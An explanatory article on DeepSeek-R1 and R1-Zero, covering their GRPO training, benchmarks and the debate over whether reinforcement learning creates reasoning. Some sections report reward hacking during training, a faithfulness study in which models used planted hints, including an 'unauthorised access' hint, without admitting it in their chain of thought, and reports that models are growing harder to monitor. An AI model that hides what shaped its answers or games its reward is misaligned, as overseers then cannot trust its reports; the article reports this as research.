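# DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and the spread of open reasoning models in 2025

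## What was DeepSeek-R1, and how did it make "reasoning model" a common term?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It writes out a long stretch of working before it answers a question. Users of DeepSeek's free app could read the working, and anyone with enough hardware could download the model and run it. DeepSeek also published a paper with the release on how it trained the model. A revised version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Nature* that September, and some of its figures differ from those in the January preprint.

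R1 is what is now called a reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had announced one four months earlier and used the term in its announcement. R1 brought reasoning models to a much larger audience and showed users its chain of thought.

### The basic ideas

Every language model begins as a base model, which a developer trains only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large collection of text. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has 671 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. A base model can continue text plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions and may well follow one question with another.

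Developers usually add that ability in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This works well where good examples exist, but Guo and colleagues argue that it can limit a model because people's written solutions tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts. The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which doesn't require example answers to imitate. The model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from another model trained on human preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as whether the final number matches the known solution.

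A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ordinary models will write one if prompted. Researchers showed in 2022 that adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" raised scores on reasoning problems. This helps because a model produces one token at a time and takes everything written so far as input, so it can use the earlier steps of a calculation in the later ones. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without such a prompt because RL has trained it to do so by default.

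Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run. The term does not cover the training data or the code, so it is narrower than "open source", the label DeepSeek prefers. Outsiders can study and alter an open-weight model on their own machines, which they cannot do with a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI (2024) introduced reasoning models to the public on 12 September with o1-preview, an early version of its model o1. The announcement described models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond" and later called them "these reasoning models". In a companion post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said that large-scale RL had taught the model to use its chain of thought better, for instance by catching errors or dropping an approach that was failing. Accuracy on the AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition,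 rose with the amount of RL and with the computation spent on each answer. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general chatbot model of the time.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary that a model had generated from it. Part of its argument was about safety. A chain of thought might one day let the company catch a model manipulating its users, but only if the company did not train the model to make that text comply with policy or please readers, and OpenAI did not want to show people text produced without such training. Another reason was competitive advantage. Developers who used o1 through its API (the interface by which programs call a model) still had to pay for the hidden reasoning tokens, which frustrated the programmer Simon Willison, as he wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought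 models*.

Access was narrow too. ChatGPT's Plus and Team subscribers could send o1-preview 30 messages a week at launch, and 50 from 17 September.

### The January 2025 release

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 with the words "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1" and released the code and models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The company also expressly permitted developers to train other models on R1's outputs. It offered R1 on its website under the name DeepThink from the first day.

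DeepSeek released R1 alongside an experimental companion, R1-Zero, and six smaller models. R1-Zero learned to reason by RL without first seeing worked solutions. It solved hard problems, but its text was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek made the smaller models, which have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, by distillation, training existing open-weight models (four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family) on outputs from R1's pipeline.

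R1 matches o1 more closely on some tests than on others. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with o1-1217, the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, and with two models that do not write a long chain of thought by default.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-1217 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, one attempt) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
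| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek found o1's API hard to reach from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from official reports, and the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The difference of 0.6 percentage points on AIME is less than a tenth of one question on a fifteen-question exam. "On par" is a fair description for competition mathematics and contest programming, but o1 kept a lead on science questions and a large lead on factual recall.

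The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 may be more telling, because it shares R1's base model. Most of the gap between those two columns must therefore come from what DeepSeek did after the base model was finished. The gap is very large in mathematics and small on SimpleQA, because long reasoning helps a model derive an answer but does much less to help it produce a fact it never stored.

Ordinary users liked R1 as well. On the site Chatbot Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

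### How the term spread

The term "reasoning model" entered the news with o1, and journalists were wary of it at first. Benj Edwards put "reasoning" in quotation marks in the headline of his Ars Technica article on 12 September 2024. Kylie Robison did the same at The Verge that day, and again on 5 December, when OpenAI released the full o1. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, called R1-Lite, on 20 November, and Alibaba followed with QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later.

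By 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's share price fell steeply the same day. People who had never paid for ChatGPT could now read a model's working for free. On 28 January, Ars Technica published Kyle Orland's article "How does DeepSeek R1 really fare against OpenAI's best reasoning models?", without the earlier quotation marks around "reasoning". One headline is weak evidence of a change in usage, though, and Maxwell Zeff's TechCrunch article of 5 February, about a cheap rival to o1, still put the word in quotation marks.

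DeepSeek itself did little to promote the phrase "reasoning model". Its announcement mentions "reasoning tasks" and gives programmers the model name deepseek-reasoner, but does not use the phrase.

The clearest dated remark from a competitor is in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a research post published on 3 April by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The post begins by saying that reasoning models had been "everywhere" since late 2024. That dates their popularity, at least inside the industry, to the months after o1 and before R1. The name and the first well-known product were therefore OpenAI's. R1 brought reasoning models to a wider public, but the evidence for this is more circumstantial. It consists of a place at the top of a download chart and some change in how journalists wrote. Much of the January coverage was about China, chips and money, so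 the downloads reflect curiosity about DeepSeek at least as much as interest in reasoning models.

R1 may also have changed what people took "reasoning model" to mean. In September 2024, OpenAI described its new models as ones that spent more time thinking before they responded. Seven months later, Anthropic described reasoning models as ones that "show their working", with its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the example. OpenAI's o1 barely fits that description because it showed users only summaries of its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a month after R1, so DeepSeek's openness may have pushed rivals to show more of their models' reasoning, but the only evidence for this here is the timing.

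### What the visible reasoning reveals

R1's chain of thought is the text the model produces on its way to an answer. Readers can use it to find the line where a sign flipped, or to see that the model tried another reading of the question and gave it up. The text also sounds like someone thinking, which may tempt readers to go further and treat it as a transcript of thought. In one training example that Guo and colleagues print, the user requests a short poem, and the chain of thought opens with "Okay, I need to help the user" and soon includes "Hmm".

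DeepSeek designed R1's conversational first-person voice. R1-Zero was more likely to write "we" or to avoid the first person altogether. For R1, human annotators and then a language model rewrote a set of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational first person, since users find such text more engaging. Guo and colleagues call the motive "primarily product-driven" and concede that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust". They attribute the vivid patterns mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than to any humanlike intelligence in the model.

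Later in training, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language. It scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmlessness, but only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. OpenAI had wanted to keep similar pressure off o1's chain of thought, which it left rough and hid from users. DeepSeek let users see R1's reasoning, which this training had made tidier.

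A chain of thought can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if the description is accurate, and Anthropic tested the faithfulness of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody can read a model's true process directly, so the experimenters planted an influence they could detect by adding a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, including one in which the experimenters told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and let it decide whether to use it. Some hints pointed to the right option and some to a wrong one. After confirming that the model had used the hint, the experimenters checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

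R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 19% for R1 and 41% for Claude. The unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. If R1's written reasoning leaves out a consideration, that is weak evidence that the consideration played no part.

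Anthropic tested whether more RL would make a model's written reasoning more faithful, since a model that relies more on that reasoning should be more likely to include what matters. It rewarded an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one evaluation and 20% on another.

Anthropic lists the experiment's limits: planted hints are contrived, the tests were all multiple choice, and the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed a chain of thought. On a problem too hard to solve without written working, a model might be unable to leave out its real steps. This is less reassuring for newer models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor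 AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises results in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

### DeepSeek's later models

R1 was DeepSeek's leading model only briefly. DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. On 21 August it released V3.1, which replaced separate general and reasoning models with a single model that has two modes. V3.1 writes a chain of thought before answering in thinking mode and answers directly in non-thinking mode. DeepSeek's 2025 announcement of R1 now refers programmers to a "Thinking Mode guide".

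DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, again with open weights under the MIT licence, and the finished V4-Pro on 13 August. DeepSeek then released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and updated it on 17 October.

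## How were R1-Zero and R1 trained?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using the reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a much smaller mathematics model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone, and R1 with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of RL. Some of R1's training text came from R1-Zero.

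### One step of GRPO

In each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It chose its tokens partly at random, so the answers to a question differed, and on a moderately difficult question some were right and some wrong.

A program then scored every answer with a rule-based reward. Guo and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that a mathematics answer earned 1 if its final result matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against a set of tests. Answers also earned a format reward, weighted equally, for placing their reasoning between marker tags. Nothing checked the reasoning itself, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earned as much as a sound derivation. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it found their correctness hard to determine.

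The next quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an answer did than its group. For answer *i* with reward *r*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that all 16 follow the format. The format reward adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out, leaving four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. A correct answer has a stronger effect when correct answers are rarer. If only one of the 16 had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87.

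If all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. A question is therefore useful only while the model solves it some of the time. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

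$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

Here *G* is the group size, 16. The ratio ρ is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The two versions differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them over 16 successive updates, so the model had changed 15 times before the last update.

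The clip function limits how much the updates can change the model based on one batch of old answers. Once a correct answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. DeepSeek set a very loose limit in R1's first RL stage, with ε at 10. The upper limit therefore took effect only after an elevenfold increase, and the lower limit of −9 had no effect, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. Guo and colleagues warn that a lower ε can cut off learning for many tokens, while a higher one may make training unstable.

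The last term penalises drift from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, as *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is the reference model's probability for the answer divided by the current model's. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift without keeping it close to the original base model for the whole run.

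### Why DeepSeek did without a value model

Before GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO also computes an advantage, but it uses a value model, a second network trained to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and the computer has to hold and update both. GRPO replaces the value model with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation but requires generating many answers per question.

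Long chains of thought also make it harder for the value model to predict from a partial answer whether the final one will be right, because a reasoning model may follow an approach for a thousand tokens and then abandon it. Guo and colleagues also object that PPO usually applies its KL penalty by subtracting a little reward at every token, which can discourage long answers.

In DeepSeek's own comparison, GRPO performed only slightly better than PPO. The company used both algorithms to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse at the usual setting of λ = 0.95, a parameter that controls how heavily the advantage estimate relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. PPO came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0, which minimizes that reliance. GRPO's benefits are therefore mostly that it needs less computation and is more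 convenient to use, though the test used a model far smaller than R1.

### Two biases in GRPO

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, published in March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues identified two biases in GRPO. One comes from a term in the original formula that divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. The model therefore drifts towards writing long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones.

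The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get extra weight. If a question's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its 16 advantages, a question with one correct answer in 16 has about 23% of the weight of an evenly split question without the division, and about 48% with it.

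Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems, with no loss of accuracy. They found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO programs they checked.

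Dr. GRPO also has drawbacks. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping the standard deviation gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones worth learning from. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that Dr. GRPO makes the updates noisier. The benefit can also be hard to detect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, a lead no larger than the spread between runs. But those runs lasted only 80 steps, which leaves little time for answers to grow excessively long.

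It is uncertain whether the length bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by length, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, shown above, does not, and neither do those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the supplement to the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Taken literally, R1-Zero's formula has no length bias. But it treats each answer as a single unit, while Guo and colleagues discuss clipping individual tokens, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The printed formula may therefore be shorthand for code that did divide by length.

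DeepSeek's later practice doesn't settle the matter. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) omits the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues proposed, but keeps the length term, which they proposed removing. DeepSeek also added a penalty for long answers. The bias could explain only part of why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, because answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising.

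### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Its pass@1 score on AIME 2024, the share of problems solved in one attempt, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. R1-Zero improved most on difficult questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, it soon reached 90–95% on the three easier levels, while its accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

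The score and the length of the answers both jumped at step 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at that step, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. An answer that is cut off before it states a result cannot earn the accuracy reward, so a higher limit would help most on problems that need long working. The model's use of the word "wait", which DeepSeek associates with an "aha moment", also spiked after step 8,000.

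R1-Zero was still a poor product. It mixed languages and its output was hard to read, which is unsurprising because the base model had learned both English and Chinese and the reward penalized neither fault. Its final summary gave the answer without an explanation. RL on mathematics, code and logic had also done little to improve its writing or its ability to follow instructions.

### The stages of R1

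DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and named the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand example solutions. These were the conversational rewrites of R1-Zero solutions that DeepSeek had selected for readability and correct answers. It used DeepSeek-V3 to translate any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. Through this distillation from DeepSeek's own model, Dev1 learned R1-Zero's methods in a tidier form.

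Dev2 added RL with the rule-based rewards used for R1-Zero and a new reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. DeepSeek tested the new reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more and more during training without the reward but used language consistently with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

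For Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples, so Dev3 could gain Dev2's skills only through those samples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. DeepSeek had the model from the first RL stage write several answers to each, kept the correct ones and discarded chains of thought with mixed languages or long paragraphs. DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with a reference solution when a fixed rule could not check them. The other 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many came from the data DeepSeek had used for V3.

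The final stage was another 1,700 steps of RL, which mixed reasoning problems with general requests. DeepSeek couldn't use fixed rules to score the quality of a poem or the safety of advice, so it trained two reward models for the general requests. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by DeepSeek-V3, and the other for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

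Guo and colleagues tested the model at each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (examples) | Dev2 (RL) | Dev3 (800,000 samples) | R1 (second RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
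| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, rated by a model) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but is much worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Dev1 started from the base model and never had R1-Zero's long training, so forgetting does not explain the gap. RL then raised the AIME score by 15 points for Dev2 and left the IF-Eval score almost unchanged. Dev3's clearest gain was in code editing, and the 800,000 samples used to train it included software engineering work.

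The second RL stage mainly improved answers to general questions, raising the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points. Guo and colleagues call its gains in code and mathematics marginal. That is fair for AIME, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

R1 finished behind R1-Zero on two of these tests, by 4.3 points on GPQA and 9.3 on CNMO. DeepSeek ran no experiment to find out why. Making the text readable may have reduced R1's ability somewhat, and Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow. But R1 also had different training data, and its first RL stage kept the 32,768-token limit throughout, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of readability.

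### Reward hacking and abandoned methods

DeepSeek used the two learned reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps to limit reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A reward model is a neural network with errors and biases, and the longer another model trains against it, the more of these it can exploit. When DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Using the reward models only briefly reduces reward hacking, but it also limits how much RL can improve skills that can't be checked reliably, such as writing.

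The same worry applied to process rewards, which score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. These seem a natural way to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, and *DeepSeekMath* had already described a version of GRPO that used them. For R1, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a step was correct. Labels produced by models were unreliable, and people could not label enough steps. A model trained to judge steps would also be open to reward hacking and need repeated retraining. Guo and colleagues still found such a model useful for choosing among finished answers.

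DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. The model broke its answer into parts, and a value model guided the search through possible continuations. But a text can continue in far more ways than a board game, so DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point. This cap could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also struggled to train the value model well enough for the system to keep improving.

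Process rewards, tree search and PPO all depend on a network that can judge unfinished reasoning. R1-Zero's training avoided this need by checking only the final answer. This worked for the questions DeepSeek chose, though Guo and colleagues caution that their failed attempts do not show that the other methods cannot produce good reasoning models.

### Safety results

DeepSeek tested R1's safety with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on discrimination, illegal activity, harm to people and ethics, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Without a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6%. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 22.0%. R1 shares V3's base model and had a safety reward in its last stage of training, so the extra training in reasoning did not make it safer than V3.

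With DeepSeek's external filter, the share fell to 8.5%, close to o1's 9.0%. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends any suspicious exchange to DeepSeek-V3, which checks it against written safety standards. The system can then withdraw the answer. Much of the improvement came from a rise in the refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%.

DeepSeek's online service includes the filter, but downloaded copies of R1 do not. When DeepSeek added adversarial prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the gap between the versions with and without the filter grew much wider. Guo and colleagues advise developers who run R1 to add a similar filter, but because the weights are open, developers can choose not to. Anyone with the weights can also remove R1's safety training by fine-tuning the model.

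## Did reinforcement learning create the reasoning, and could others reproduce it?

R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics during reinforcement learning (RL) that included no worked solutions. DeepSeek says the model developed checking, backtracking and other strategies by itself because correct answers earned a reward. Critics reply that DeepSeek-V3-Base could already do these things and that RL only made it do them more reliably. If RL mainly draws out what a base model already has, reproducing the results may depend more on the choice of base model than on the RL recipe.

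### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* includes part of an answer that an intermediate version of R1-Zero gave to an algebra problem. For *a* > 1, the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

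Stopping there was sensible because squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four roots, *x* = (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation. But the printed extract ends soon after the restart, when the model has only repeated the squaring it had just done, so readers cannot tell whether the interruption helped.

DeepSeek also counted ten words that three experts associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training. The list includes "but" and "however", though, and the answers also grew much longer during training. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH problems averaged 4,965 characters, eight times V3-Base's average of 621. If DeepSeek counted words per answer rather than per thousand words, longer answers alone could explain the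 increase.

Use of the word "wait" rose more abruptly. It was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and longer answers give the model more room to reconsider. DeepSeek reports no run without that change, so its data cannot separate the two explanations.

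### Reflection before RL

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from the MATH training set, using R1-Zero's prompt, and looked for self-reflection in the answers. They searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, and had GPT-4o-mini check the answers as well. V3-Base reflected fairly often before any RL, so RL did not create the behaviour, although R1-Zero reflected more often. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

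Liu and colleagues then tested whether reflection made R1-Zero more accurate. For each question that had prompted reflection at least once in eight attempts, they sampled 100 answers and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection may still help, since a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly, which would lower the accuracy of the reflective answers. Liu and colleagues also allow that reflection may help the model explore during training. Whatever part reflection played, RL improved the model greatly, correcting most of V3-Base's wrong answers.

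V3-Base must have picked up the habit from its training text. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have been reproducing reasoning that V3-Base had learned from an earlier reasoning model. This is less likely because V3-Base's data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1.

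In reply, DeepSeek describes a separate experiment in which it applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba released the model, it scored 18.1%, against 4.6%. The gain therefore did not depend on text from o1. It may still have depended on human writing in which people check and correct themselves, and the experiment does not show what the base model could have solved with more attempts.

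### The pass@k dispute

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 20% of the time and B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts | Base model: A | Base model: B | Base model: average | After RL: average |
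|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | about 100% | 50% |

RL quadrupled this model's single-attempt score, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts. If RL had taught the model to solve new problems, its score should have stayed ahead with many attempts too.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on held-out olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

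| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Their evidence for the narrowing is weaker than the rest. When they compared six RL algorithms on the same test, four finished within one point of the base model's pass@256, and three of those were slightly above it.

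Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024, the largest number Yue and colleagues used. To check for this, they removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of six problems, and the RL model for four of six. These samples are tiny, but the results show the same pattern in programming, where a model rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

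A more serious limitation is that they did not test R1-Zero. Their longest run in this experiment used about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million. DeepSeek reports a pass@64 of 90.0% for R1 on AIME 2024 but gives no matching figure for V3-Base, so the most relevant comparison is missing.

### When RL does extend a model

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed every time, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which had already been trained on R1's solutions.

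Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. The exact training data of commercial base models is unknown, so they trained their own 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic word problems needing 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses. RL raised pass@1 on problems in that range but left pass@128 unchanged. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20.

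RL also depended on what the model had seen in pre-training. In experiments with models thousands of times smaller than V3-Base, RL extended a model's skills to a new kind of story when that kind made up 1% of the pre-training data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. Those percentages won't apply to V3-Base, given the difference in size and because the small models saw only one type of problem. The need for some prior exposure should still apply, because GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer fails.

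Results from 2026 fit this explanation. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary RL with a version that adds a little help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the model's limit, fine-tuned the model on teacher solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the assisted version raised it by 9.8. The new ability may therefore have come from the teacher, with RL making it reliable.

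*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clearer gain from RL on a less familiar task, writing formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 85.7% of the problems before RL and 96.3% after. The RL model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed one that the earlier version solved. However, the RL started from a fine-tuned model, so this is not a test of RL on a base model.

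R1-Zero's case lies between these. Competition mathematics is common on the web, which favours the view that RL sharpened existing skills. But V3-Base solved few AIME problems in one attempt, so many of them may have been near the limit of its ability, where RL can extend what a model can do.

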